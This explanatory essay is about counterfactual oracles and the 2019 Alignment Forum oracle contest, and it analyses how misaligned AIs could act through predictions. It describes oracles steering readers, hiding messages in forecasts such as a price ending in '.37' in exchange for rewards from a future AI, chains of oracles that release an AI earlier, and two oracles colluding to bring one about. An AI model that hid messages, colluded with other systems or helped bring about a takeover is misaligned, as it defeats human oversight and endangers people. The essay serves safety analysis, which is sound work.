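# Counterfactual predictions of futures shaped by other AI systems

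## The counterfactual oracle of 2017 and what it leaves open

An oracle, in the AI safety literature, is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. People who worry about letting very capable systems act freely have long seen oracles as a more cautious option, because the AI only makes forecasts and humans make the decisions. The answers still affect what people do, however, so an oracle can in principle use them to steer its readers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed removing the incentive to do this by rewarding the oracle only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer. They named this design the counterfactual oracle, because it predicts a world in which its answer goes unread. Other AI systems may be active in that world. If one of them is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not want, an accurate prediction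 may carry that system's words or plans to people in the real world. Language models raise a related problem, since they predict text and people can ask them for documents that nobody has written yet.

### Why an ordinary oracle may manipulate

Armstrong and O'Rourke make a deliberately pessimistic assumption about what an oracle could do even if engineers had sealed it off perfectly, so that it affected the outside world only through its answers. In their model the oracle picks one output from a list, and at least one output on the list would lead its readers to release the oracle, which brings the highest reward available. An oracle that maximises reward would pick such an output. Nobody knows whether one exists for any real system, but Armstrong and O'Rourke reason that a design that is safe under the worst assumption will also be safe under milder ones.

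A question-answering system can cause trouble without escaping. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues imagine a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. The prediction makes investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. If the system is rewarded for being right, it earns full reward by causing the event it predicted. Human forecasters already have such effects. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) mentions economic forecasts that move market prices and election predictions that change turnout, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) adds crime predictions that redirect police.

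Often more than one answer would come true once people heard it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed while her investors are listening. An answer of 0.1 would prove correct because it would discourage everyone, but 0.9 would also prove correct because it would bring in money and effort. Accuracy alone cannot determine which answer to report, so whatever determines that choice also determines what happens to the company. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out a research programme for AI that predicts and does not act, lists this freedom to choose among self-fulfilling answers as one way agency could re-emerge in a pure predictor.

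### A reward for unread answers

A user asks the counterfactual oracle about some measurable quantity F, such as a share price next week, and the oracle produces an answer o. A random draw then decides whether people see it. Usually they do, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. With a small probability, an erasure event E occurs instead. In that case no human ever sees the answer, and an automatic system records it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer came. Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as R' = I_E R, where R is the reward for accuracy and I_E is 1 if erasure occurs and 0 otherwise.

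For R they use a proper scoring rule, a formula S(F, o) whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Any strictly convex, differentiable function g supplies one:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o)

With g(o) = o², this equals F² − (F − o)². The oracle's answer has no influence on F² when nobody reads it, so the rule penalizes squared error. The oracle's expected reward is the probability of erasure multiplied by 𝔼(S(F, o) | E), where 𝔼 denotes expected value. The best answer is o = 𝔼(F | E), the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. The derivation also relies on 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E), which means that, given erasure, the outcome does not depend on the answer.

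In an invented example, the erasure chance is 1 in 100. If nobody reads the forecast, the share price will be $50 with probability 0.8 and $40 with probability 0.2, an average of $48. Publishing a forecast of $48 or $50 does not change those odds, but publishing a forecast of $0 starts a panic that takes the price to $0. The score is minus the squared error.

| Answer | Ordinary oracle, always read and scored | Counterfactual oracle, score given erasure | Counterfactual oracle, expected reward |
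|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | −16 | −16 | −0.16 |
| 50 | −20 | −20 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | −2,320 | −23.20 |

The ordinary oracle scores highest by giving the answer that wrecks the company. For the counterfactual oracle, that answer scores by far the worst of the three, because the oracle earns a score only where there was no panic. The erasure chance multiplies every row equally, so 48 would still score highest at a chance of 1 in 1,000. A low chance slows training, though, because the oracle gets feedback only from erased answers. At 1 in 100, it takes about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored answers.

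The scheme also limits what people can usefully ask, because the automatic scoring system must be able to find the true answer when an erasure occurs. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment in the event of an erasure. The scoring system must also be secure against manipulation.

Later work relaxed some of the 2017 design's requirements. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, found that the counterfactual approach does not need a reward and also works for a plain sequence predictor. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, avoided real-world erasures by having the oracle compute its answer inside a model in which people always see a blank screen. The learning system then has to predict reactions to a blank screen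 without having observed any, whereas the 2017 design observes some during its occasional real erasures.

### An answer about a different world

A counterfactual oracle's answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, which is not the world of the person who does. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the gap in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, where company number i earns 26 − i if nobody sees the forecast. If the forecast is public, the company earns 70% of that original profit plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicted. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts, which nobody saw, but not on public ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 gets a forecast of 6 and ends up earning 7.8. A public forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the counterfactual oracle's training does not reward giving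 it.

Heitzig regards this as a defect in the question. Anyone who reads the reply is not in a world where it went unread, so the answer "describes the wrong world" whenever the outcome depends on what the reader believes. He proposes instead that the oracle report a set of probabilities, fixed by a rule that leaves it no choice, and that the answer be allowed to influence events. His objection matters for predictions about share prices and startups, but hardly at all for next week's weather. It concerns how useful the answers are and does not refute the 2017 argument about incentives.

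That argument also has a graphical form. Everitt and colleagues draw a decision problem as a diagram with a node for the system's answer, a node for its reward, and arrows for causes. They prove that a system can have an incentive to influence some part of the world only if a path of arrows leads from that part to the reward. For an ordinary oracle, arrows run from the answer to the world and on to the reward, so it has both the incentive and the means to influence the world. The counterfactual oracle has two modes. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, which removes the arrows into the reward and therefore the incentive. The system can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, and then no arrow runs from the answer to the world, so it lacks the means.

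Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, represent both cases in one diagram with two copies of the world state, one actual and one counterfactual. The answer affects the actual copy, but the reward depends only on the counterfactual one. Because no path leads from the actual world to the reward, the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world, which also removes self-fulfilling prophecies. This result applies to an oracle that optimises the stated reward. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* leaves open whether training yields a predictor of the real world or of a counterfactual one, since different learned policies can fit the same training data.

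### Who else shapes the predicted world

The diagrams for the counterfactual oracle include only one decision-maker. The actions of other people and machines are part of the world-state node, and the reward still depends on the counterfactual copy of that node. Erasing an answer stops it from influencing its readers but leaves all other influences in place.

Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed one instance of this problem. Suppose that when the first oracle's answer is erased, its users put the question to a second oracle. The users wanted 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome with both answers unread, but the first oracle's best answer is 𝔼(F | E₁), which includes people's reactions to the second oracle. Holtman makes the same point about people who respond to a blank screen by consulting another system. The 2017 remedy is that users should not ask again after an erasure. Users can follow that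 rule, but they have no similar way to ensure that no misaligned AI built by somebody else is at work before the outcome arrives. That worry came up in 2019, during a public contest on uses for oracles.

A misaligned AI in the predicted world could reach the oracle's real readers by two routes. The first requires only that the oracle report its prediction faithfully. Suppose a user asks for the text of a newspaper's front page a year from now. In the world where nobody reads the answer, a misaligned AI has gained control of the newspaper and prints an article that persuades readers to install a certain program. The counterfactual oracle, which aims only at accuracy, correctly predicts the article and shows it to the user. The article need not target the oracle's users, since propaganda written for readers in the predicted world could also persuade readers here. Every step of the 2017 derivation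 holds even though a misaligned AI wrote the outcome F. F does not depend on the answer, and 𝔼(F | E) is exactly what the oracle should report.

The other route is for the AI in the predicted world to offer a reward for answers that suit it, using its power over the outcome or the scoring machine. In the share price example, suppose the ending ".37" stands for a message that the AI would like people to receive. If it comes to power, it will force the price to match the oracle's forecast exactly if the forecast ends in .37, and will otherwise leave the market alone. An honest forecast of 48 has an expected score of −16. A forecast of 48.37 scores 0 if the AI comes to power and has an expected score of about −16.14 if it does not. The slanted answer therefore has the higher expected score once the oracle puts the chance of such an AI above roughly 0.85%. Such an offer breaks the equation 𝔼(F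 | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E), since the outcome depends on the answer again even though no human has read it. It also assumes an AI willing to give the reward for a benefit that it gets only in a world where the erasure did not happen. That is a strange thing to want, and the assumption needs its own argument.

An outside AI can't influence a predictor by offering it a reward if the predictor has no stake in any reward, but the predictor could still pass on that AI's harmful text by faithfully reporting it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the most developed current proposal of this kind, describes a system that learns from a fixed dataset, with no training signal from the effects of its own deployed answers. The paper proves a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The argument covers misalignment arising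 inside the predictor and leaves the case of several interacting predictors to future work. The predictor is also meant to model other agents' planning and deception honestly, which includes reporting them faithfully. The proposal's guardrail could help, because it withholds an answer when the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. A page of a misaligned AI's propaganda might well trigger it. How much this helps depends on whether the designers specified the right harm and whether the predictor recognises it in the text.

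### Numbers and texts

How much of another system's work can reach the user through the oracle's answer depends on what the user asked for. A share price below $655.36, given to the nearest cent, has 65,536 possible values, or 16 bits. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, has room for 24,000 bits, enough for an argument, a set of instructions or a short program. The low-bandwidth oracle, the other design in the 2017 paper, limits this by restricting the system to a short list of safe answers. The counterfactual oracle has no such restriction. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that it can answer many questions within one erasure event, with the scores added together. At 16 bits each, 1,500 share prices have room for as much information as the page.

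Asking for a single number gives further protection, because an expected value averages over all the futures that the oracle considers possible. If there is a 1% chance that a misaligned AI will control the market and push the price to $90, the best answer moves from $48 to 0.99 × $48 + 0.01 × $90 = $48.42. The reader sees only a 42-cent change in the forecast.

An oracle that predicts a newspaper page can't average the possible pages, so it has to produce a particular one. If an AI controls the page in 1% of the futures the oracle considers possible, and the oracle draws a page at random from those futures, it reproduces the AI's page word for word one time in a hundred. Asking for the most likely page can be worse. The 2017 paper includes a reward for questions of this form, under which the oracle names the most probable value of a variable along with its probability. Human journalists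 could write the page in a vast number of slightly different ways. If the 99% of futures without the AI are spread evenly over a million possible pages, each of those pages has a probability of about one in a million. An AI that wants its text to come through can print the same page in every future it controls, which gives that page a probability of one in a hundred. The oracle then correctly names the AI's page as the most likely, although no such AI exists in 99% of futures.

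## The concern is raised in 2019

The concern about other AIs in the predicted world came up in the summer of 2019, when Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle. He set aside $350 each for the best question to a counterfactual oracle and the best question to a low-bandwidth oracle, and $300 for interesting ideas that did not quite work. Entrants posted their ideas as comments on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, so they could criticise one another's proposals until the contest closed at the end of August.

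A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if no one read its answer, so Armstrong suggested having people commit to doing something informative in that case. For example, a donor deciding which AI safety project to support could commit to funding two randomly chosen teams for a year if the answer stays hidden, and to comparing their results at the end. The donor could then ask the oracle to predict which team would beat the others most consistently.

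### Posts that nobody has written yet

Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the Alignment Forum, proposed asking a counterfactual oracle for the forum's best posts of some future period. In an erasure event, nobody would see the answer, and researchers would go on writing and voting as usual. At the end of the period, a machine-learning model would compare the predicted posts with the ones that received the most votes, and the oracle would earn a reward for similarity. Usually, people would see the answer and have the research long before they could have written it themselves. Dai thought this could speed up safety research considerably and would be safe, because the oracle would only show researchers posts like the ones they would have written anyway. But he saw a risk that the oracle might produce text that exploits flaws in the comparison model.

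The commenter wizzwizz4 objected that the plan would be very dangerous if the oracle had ulterior motives. Chris Leong asked about a danger that arises even if it has none. A different AI might have written some of the posts in the predicted world to manipulate the forum's readers, and an oracle that aims only at accuracy would reproduce those posts if they were popular enough. Dai replied that, if this was a realistic concern for the period in question, the oracle could predict a more secure forum, such as a private one inside a safety research team.

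A private forum keeps out an AI that posts under false names, but it gives less protection against one that has broken into the team's computers. It gives no protection against an AI that has already persuaded the team's members of something false, because they would write the posts themselves and believe them.

### A message to one's past self

Another poster, cousin_it, suggested a more flexible question. The oracle's user promises that if the answer stays hidden, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past self. They then ask the oracle to predict that message. It could contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters, and the user does not have to choose in advance.

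In the same comment, cousin_it warned against using a series of oracles to relay messages from further ahead. A misaligned AI that came to power along the way could replace the messages with its own, making its rise much more likely. The same problem, cousin_it said, affected all high-bandwidth counterfactual oracles, whose answers are long enough to hold such a message. Dai replied that Leong had made a similar point, but said he had not realised until then how general it was. He thought it might also affect other proposals, including human imitation and iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help. These methods depend on predicting what people would write or decide, and other AIs may influence those people.

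In a further comment, cousin_it concluded that high-bandwidth oracles are "dangerous and shouldn't be used". The argument has five premises:

1. In the world where nobody reads the oracle's answer, a misaligned AI may come to power before the end of the prediction horizon.
2. That AI can write or alter the text that the oracle has to predict.
3. It wants people in the world where the answer does reach its readers to see its text.
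4. The oracle predicts the text accurately enough for its content to survive.
5. Some of the real readers do what the text asks, and this helps a misaligned AI come to power here.

How likely a misaligned AI is to appear in time depends on the horizon and on what else people have built. Over a single week in 2019 the chance was tiny, although cousin_it thought that oracles with overlapping horizons could pass messages back from decades ahead. Dai asked whether entrants should imagine a world much like their own or one with many AIs almost as capable as the oracle. Armstrong did not answer this, and said only that an ideal entry would need as few assumptions as possible.

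In an entry about predicting future newspapers and journals, Dai noted that the oracle could not foresee a disaster severe enough to disable the oracle or its feedback system, which might give its users a false sense of security. An AI takeover would therefore appear in the predictions if the AI kept the feedback system running, but not if it wrecked the system on its way to power. An AI that wanted to tell the oracle's readers something would have a reason to keep the system running.

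The oracle must also be able to work out what the AI would write. An oracle much weaker than the AI might correctly predict that the AI will be writing but imitate its arguments poorly. The text must also persuade people who may know where it could have come from. Short answers leave less room for persuasion, but cousin_it saw a milder problem even for low-bandwidth oracles. Dai had suggested having such an oracle pick the action with the best consequences from a list, with human judges scoring the results later. If one of the actions would stop a misaligned AI, cousin_it argued, the oracle would advise against it, because the AI could give the oracle full reward once in power.

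### How much risk one message carries

Suppose the oracle draws one message at random from the futures it considers possible, and a misaligned AI controls the message in 10% of them. The user then has a 10% chance of reading a message written by the AI. If readers always did what such a message asked, reading the drawn message would carry about the same chance of disaster as living through the whole prediction horizon. With a one-year horizon, the user would face the 10% risk once from reading the message and again during the year itself, for a total of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If the user read ten messages drawn separately, the chance that the AI wrote at least one would be 65%. Ten articles from a single sampled future count as one draw, because the AI controls either all of them or none.

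In cousin_it's view, the danger is greatest if people come to depend on oracles for AI safety work. The oracle predicts what would happen in a world where it is silent, and a safety project that needs the oracle will do worse there. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover in the next year is 10% without the oracle's help and 4% with it. The users live in the safer world, but the message they receive comes from the riskier one, so there is a 10% chance that an AI wrote it.

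The size of this gap depends on how much an erasure removes. In the design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, an erasure hides one answer, so a project that receives hundreds of answers would lose little. But users are also meant not to ask again after an erasure, and in a sample entry Armstrong had them wait a month before asking any oracle the question. A longer or broader ban on questions keeps the influence of other oracles out of the prediction, though it also makes the predicted world more dangerous if safety work needs oracles.

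One commenter on *Contest* suggested the opposite approach of deliberately making the erased world safer. People could arrange in advance to have extra power if an erasure occurred, perhaps even enough to halt AI research. Erasures are rare, so the expected burden might be small. But companies and governments would have to agree beforehand to give up that power whenever a random draw required it, and then keep their word.

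Dai called cousin_it's conclusion "too categorical", because using such oracles might still be the best option for some probabilities. Extending the example above can show which ones. A genuine message lowers the year's risk from 10% to 4%. An AI's message either causes a takeover or, if readers ignore it, leaves the risk at 10%. The second column assumes that a message from one month ahead is as helpful as one from a year ahead, and that the risk is spread evenly over the year, which gives the AI a 0.9% chance of controlling the one-month message.

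| How often readers act on an AI's message | Total risk, message from one year ahead | Total risk, message from one month ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 13.6% | 4.8% |
| Half the time | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| One time in ten | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Without the oracle, the risk is 10%, so with a one-year horizon, reading the message does more harm than good only if readers act on more than 60% of the messages that an AI writes. The one-month horizon is better in every row, though a message from one month in the future would probably help less than assumed in the table.

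cousin_it agreed with Dai. An earlier comment by cousin_it, that people should use oracles less as the risk from misaligned AI grows, still holds for uses such as picking lottery numbers, whose benefit stays the same however dangerous the world becomes. It is less clear for safety work, because the oracle's help may be worth more when there is more risk to reduce.

### Would the AI pay for it?

Dai also questioned whether the AI would want to send a message. By the time it comes to power in the erased world, the oracle's answer has already gone unread there, and the AI can't change that. Sending a message to readers in the other world would use some of its resources and bring no benefit in its own. cousin_it's argument therefore works only if the AI would pay in a decision problem called counterfactual mugging.

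The original version, *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), describes Omega, a completely honest being that can predict people's decisions. Omega has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and it asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. Paying seems absurd, since the coin has landed and you can no longer win the $10,000. Before the toss, however, someone who would pay can expect to gain 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and someone who would refuse can expect nothing. You cannot sign a contract in advance, because you learn about the game only after the toss.

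Decision theories disagree about what to do. Causal decision theory recommends whichever action has the best effects from now on, so it refuses to pay. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) accepts that refusing is the best action at that point, but notes that an agent cannot both refuse and follow the policy that does best on average. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a policy as a map from observations to actions. An agent that uses policy selection chooses the best map before taking its own observations into account, then follows it. Decision theorists call this approach updateless, and Dai himself had proposed updateless decision theory in 2009.

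*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent problem that needs no superhuman predictor. Alice receives a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states the probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she always shows low cards, she loses nothing on them, but Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on each high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob's best estimate is one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. She therefore does better on average by hiding low cards, even though she would lose nothing in that round by showing one.

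In the oracle's case, the erasure event corresponds to tails, and the oracle plays Omega's role by predicting what the AI would do. Suppose the chance of erasure is 1%, the AI loses 1 unit of whatever it values by sending the message, success in the other world is worth 100 units, and readers there have a 10% chance of acting on the message. An AI that judges whole policies compares an expected gain of 0.99 × 0.10 × 100 = 9.9 with an expected loss of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. An AI that cares only about its actual world expects to lose 1 unit and gain nothing.

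For the AI that judges policies, this is a far better trade than Nesov's. The expected gain is 990 times the expected loss, compared with 100 times in the coin toss, because erasures are rare and the AI seldom has to give anything up. Erasing half of all answers would reduce the ratio to 10, which would still make the trade worthwhile. The AI may be unlikely to arise, but if the oracle draws its message at random from possible futures, that probability multiplies the gain and the loss equally, so the ratio stays the same.

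It is uncertain which kind of reasoner a misaligned AI would be. *Embedded Agency* points out that updateless reasoning makes sense only if an earlier self could have foreseen every possible situation. An AI built months after the erasure had no earlier self at the time of the draw. To justify paying, it would have to adopt the point of view of someone who did not yet know the result, and it might see no reason to do so.

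An AI that already exists when the user asks the question could commit itself before the oracle makes its prediction. If the oracle can tell, the commitment affects the prediction by ordinary cause and effect, so a causal decision theorist would have reason to make it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* applies similar reasoning to a related puzzle, observing that a causal decision theorist would rewrite its own source code beforehand to avoid choosing causally later. Dai's condition therefore rules out fewer AIs in a world that already contains capable ones.

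*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note from 2026, gives a little evidence about current systems. When asked which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory, a close relative of the updateless approach, in 100 out of 100 samples. Training can push models the other way. The researchers trained another model, Kimi K2.6, on games in which it could cooperate with a copy of itself or defect, and scored each attempt relative to the others in its group. Defecting never scored below the group's average, and after training the model was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct.

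These results concern what models say when asked, which may differ from what they would do when it would leave them worse off. Cooperating with a copy is also an easier test than counterfactual mugging. An agent might cooperate because its own choice is evidence of what its copy will do, yet refuse to pay the $100 after seeing the coin land tails. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on capable AIs being causal reasoners by default.

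### Text written for the predicted world's own readers

In June 2020 Armstrong announced the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Dai won the $350 prize for counterfactual oracles. Armstrong thought the best suggestions asked the oracle what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult piece of work, and that Dai's were the most useful of these. cousin_it received $150 for pointing out the flaw that appears when oracles have overlapping horizons. Dai had proposed, in a comment under Armstrong's *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* (2019), that some of the money go to people who point out flaws in other people's entries. Leong, who had pointed out the overlapping-horizons flaw first, was not among the winners.

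The problem Leong asked about does not require overlapping horizons or an AI that would pay in counterfactual mugging. This is an inference from the two proposals, and Dai and cousin_it did not draw the distinction in their exchange. The forum's readers in the predicted world are the same researchers who will read the oracle's answer in the real one. A misaligned AI that wanted them to adopt a weak safety test or run a certain program would have reasons within its own world to write persuasive posts. As with propaganda in a future newspaper, those posts could reach the real researchers, who have the same habits and blind spots, even if the AI did not know the oracle existed. Its incentive to write them would be strongest before it had taken power, while it still needed to persuade people, so the oracle could pick up its influence from futures in which no takeover has happened yet.

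Dai's condition matters much more for cousin_it's own design. Nobody in the predicted world acts on a message to a past self, so an AI there has a reason to tamper with it only if it cares about the other world. But the person who writes the message has spent a week in the predicted world, and if an AI there has convinced them that a certain program is safe, they may sincerely recommend it to their past self. A user who wanted to rely on Dai's condition would therefore have to ask for text that has no audience in the predicted world, and choose a writer whom other AIs have had little chance to influence.

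## Chains of oracles and rewards from a future AI

An AI in the predicted world can influence an oracle by offering it a reward, as with the share price forecast that ended in .37. On 22 November 2019, Armstrong published an analysis of what such offers could do when many oracles are in use. He started from cousin_it's warning about messages passing from oracle to oracle, and found several ways to reduce the danger but no clean solution.

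### How the chain runs backwards

Suppose an oracle predicts on day 0 the value of a variable on day 2. In the world where nobody reads the answer, a misaligned AI comes to power on day 1 and takes control of the variable. It can then reward the oracle by setting the variable to match the answer, or by breaking into the scoring machine and giving the oracle the highest reward. It does so only if the answer contains a message that would have persuaded people to release a misaligned AI sooner. An oracle that foresees this and maximises its reward will include the message. Usually people do read the answer, and they then release a misaligned AI on day 0, a day earlier than otherwise.

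Suppose another oracle answered on day −1 about day 1. The AI that arrives unaided on day 1 comes too late to reward it, but the AI that people release on day 0 arrives in time to make the same offer. The day −1 answer therefore also contains a message, and people who read it release an AI that day. That AI can then reward an oracle that answered on day −2, and so on.

| Oracle answers on | It predicts | AI that can reward it | Its readers release an AI on |
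|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 2 | Arrives on day 1 without any oracle's help | Day 0 |
| Day −1 | Day 1 | Arrives on day 0, because of the answer given that day | Day −1 |
| Day −2 | Day 0 | Arrives on day −1, because of the answer given that day | Day −2 |

Thirty such oracles, one a day, would bring the AI's arrival forward by a month. Each AI in the chain must be willing to pay in counterfactual mugging, but the oracles only need to work out which answer scores highest.

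A future AI can influence oracles further back in a chain by offering rewards than by having its text copied. Suppose that in 10% of futures an AI controls the text an oracle is predicting, and readers act on half of the AI's messages. If the oracle copies a text at random from those futures, an AI appears early with a chance of 5%. For the oracle one step back, the chance that an AI controls the text is then 5%, and its readers release an AI with a chance of 2.5%. The risk halves at every step, leaving aside any new AIs that arise along the way. A reward-maximising oracle instead includes the AI's message every time once the chance of the AI's offer passes some threshold (0.85% in the share price example). The early AI then appears about half the time, so the chance for the next oracle back is about 50%, far above the threshold. The risk doesn't shrink towards zero at earlier steps, but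 this requires oracles that choose their answers for the sake of reward.

### What the chain needs

The horizons need not be two days long, but they must overlap by enough. Let h be the length of the horizon, g the time between one oracle's answer and the next, and d the time that passes between people reading a message and the resulting AI controlling whatever the earlier oracle predicted. Each link then requires

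g + d < h

With a two-day horizon and a one-day gap, people must release the AI, and the AI must gain control, within a day. An earlier oracle gets no reward for a message that leads to a misaligned AI some years later, because its horizon will have ended. The chain is therefore hard to start if people would have to build an AI from nothing, and easier if a capable model already exists and the message only has to persuade somebody to remove its restrictions.

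Armstrong also assumed that the misaligned AI at the far end of the chain would have arisen even if every oracle had answered honestly. He thought the chain could only hasten such an AI's arrival, so preventing misaligned AIs altogether would also remove the chain. That would be the best remedy, but it is the least available. Aligned AIs might use the chain too, with much less harmful results, but Armstrong worried about a future in which only the misaligned ones would pay in counterfactual mugging. The chain would then favour them even if aligned AIs were more common. A commenter suggested that many possible AIs competing to influence the same oracle might cancel out each other's influence, but their demands might not conflict.

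### Two oracles that trade

cousin_it soon questioned whether the chain needs an AI that would have arisen anyway. Two oracles running at the same time, with separate erasure events, might cooperate to bring about an AI that rewards them both. Armstrong described such a trade on 25 November 2019. Each oracle hides in its answer the design of an AI that will reward the other. When people read the first oracle's answer but not the second's, they build an AI that makes the second oracle's answer come true. The same happens with the roles reversed. The counterfactual oracle earns nothing in worlds where people read its answer, so it can give away those worlds at almost no cost.

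In an invented example, a perfect score is 1. An honest forecast scores 0.80 on average in an ordinary world, and a forecast with a hidden message scores 0.79 because the message makes it less accurate. Each answer has a 1% chance of being erased, and readers always act on a message they see. The resulting AI raises the other oracle's score to 1 if that oracle also sent a message, and otherwise leaves its score unchanged. The table gives an oracle's expected score when its own answer goes unread.

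| | Other oracle answers honestly | Other oracle hides a message |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Answer with a hidden message | 0.79 | 0.998 |

The trade would still be worthwhile if readers acted on more than about 5% of the messages. An oracle that expects the other to keep the bargain has no reason to break it. But an oracle that expects an honest partner does best by being honest, so something has to lead the oracles to expect a trade.

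Two oracles that use functional or updateless decision theory might create it just by recognising their similarity. Armstrong considered a group of purely causal oracles safe, but warned that one causal oracle among other kinds is not. Someone else could build an oracle with fewer precautions, and that oracle could commit to sending a message. If the causal oracle can tell that it has, it is choosing from the right-hand column of the table, where a message scores higher. Building only one oracle isn't enough either, because, as a commenter pointed out, it would have to be sure that no others existed. Another participant imagined an oracle that is asked about tomorrow's weather. It suspects that there are others like it, so it answers with a plea to reward all oracles that do the same. An oracle that knows less about the world has more reason for such suspicions, so the problem could arise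 early in the technology's development.

Some language models cooperate when told that their partner is similar to them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Without information about their partner, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told the models how similar their partner was to them, as a percentage score. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, and never cooperated at 100%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly considered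 their own payoff, and as the score rose, they argued more often that similar players would choose alike.

As in the oracles' trade, the players cannot talk to each other. The game is a harder test in one respect, because each player can gain by cheating. It is easier in other respects, because the researchers told the models who they were playing, how similar the partner was and what each move would earn. An oracle would have to guess that a partner exists and what message that partner expects. Cooperation also fell when Kundu and colleagues used a game with more than two players. The experiment used ten samples per decision, with models playing for points in a prompt, so it gives only weak evidence about an oracle's choices.

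Low-bandwidth oracles can collude using purely causal reasoning if they answer in turn. The first gives one fragment of a dangerous design, the second sees it and adds the next, and all of them are rewarded if an AI appears within their horizons. Counterfactual oracles have no incentive to join this kind of collusion, because it works only in worlds where people read the answers.

### Two oracles that only simulate the world

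Another commenter argued that an AI could emerge from oracles that have no goals. Suppose one oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, each simulates the world without itself, and both forecasts encode the same misaligned AI. The share price oracle simulates a world in which people read the crop forecast and build the AI, which then manipulates the stock market so that prices encode it. The crop oracle simulates a world in which people build the AI from the share price forecast, and the AI manipulates crop yields in the same way. Each forecast is accurate given the other. This requires no intent from either oracle, so making them short-sighted or causal would not help.

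*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes two ways an oracle could end up having to predict another oracle's answer. In the first, two companies each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but includes the effect of the other's, so each may revise its prediction in response to the other until the two agree. In the second, a single oracle predicts a world in which it doesn't exist. People there want an answer, so they build a replacement, and the first oracle must predict the replacement's answer too.

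Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with fictional companies shows how a chain of oracles can change a forecast. One company earns 6 if nobody sees a forecast, and otherwise 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast. If a counterfactual oracle predicts 6, a second oracle that accounts for people reading that prediction predicts 7.8. An oracle responding to 7.8 predicts 8.88, the next predicts 9.53, and the sequence approaches 10.5, the only self-fulfilling forecast. The loop is harmless in this case.

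The commenter's loop is possible in principle, but the argument includes no reason why two oracles would reach it. Forecasts that start from honest estimates and adjust step by step, as in the profit example, are very unlikely to arrive at the code of a working AI. Suppose instead that each oracle draws its answer at random from possible futures, with a tiny chance that the other's answer contains such code. If readers act on the code only some of the time, that chance shrinks each round. The danger is greater if something makes the loop more likely. For example, an oracle might search for the pair of answers that makes the world easiest to predict, and *Underspecification of Oracle AI* includes the suggestion that the most predictable worlds may be ones that a misaligned AI controls.

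To fix this, the commenter proposed that each oracle imagine its algorithm returning a blank wherever it runs, including inside other oracles. That would work for copies of the oracle, but another participant objected that an oracle of a different design could still answer, and that the person asking would have to know about it to exclude it.

### Silencing the other oracles

Armstrong's first remedy extends the same idea to other oracles. The oracle would predict a world in which people read neither its answer nor any answer that another oracle publishes before the prediction horizon ends. No other oracle could cause an AI to be built in that world, which breaks both the chain and the trade. An AI that arises without help from oracles could still reward the oracle, so the first link of the chain remains.

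This works only if someone can specify exactly which systems count as oracles. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives no clean definition, because trading programs and even human forecasters can also make self-fulfilling predictions. The erasures must also coincide often enough to provide training. If two oracles each have an independent 1% chance of erasure, both go unread one time in 10,000. With five oracles, all go unread one time in 10 billion. A shared random draw keeps the chance at 1%, but every maker has to use it, including rivals and anyone with a secret oracle.

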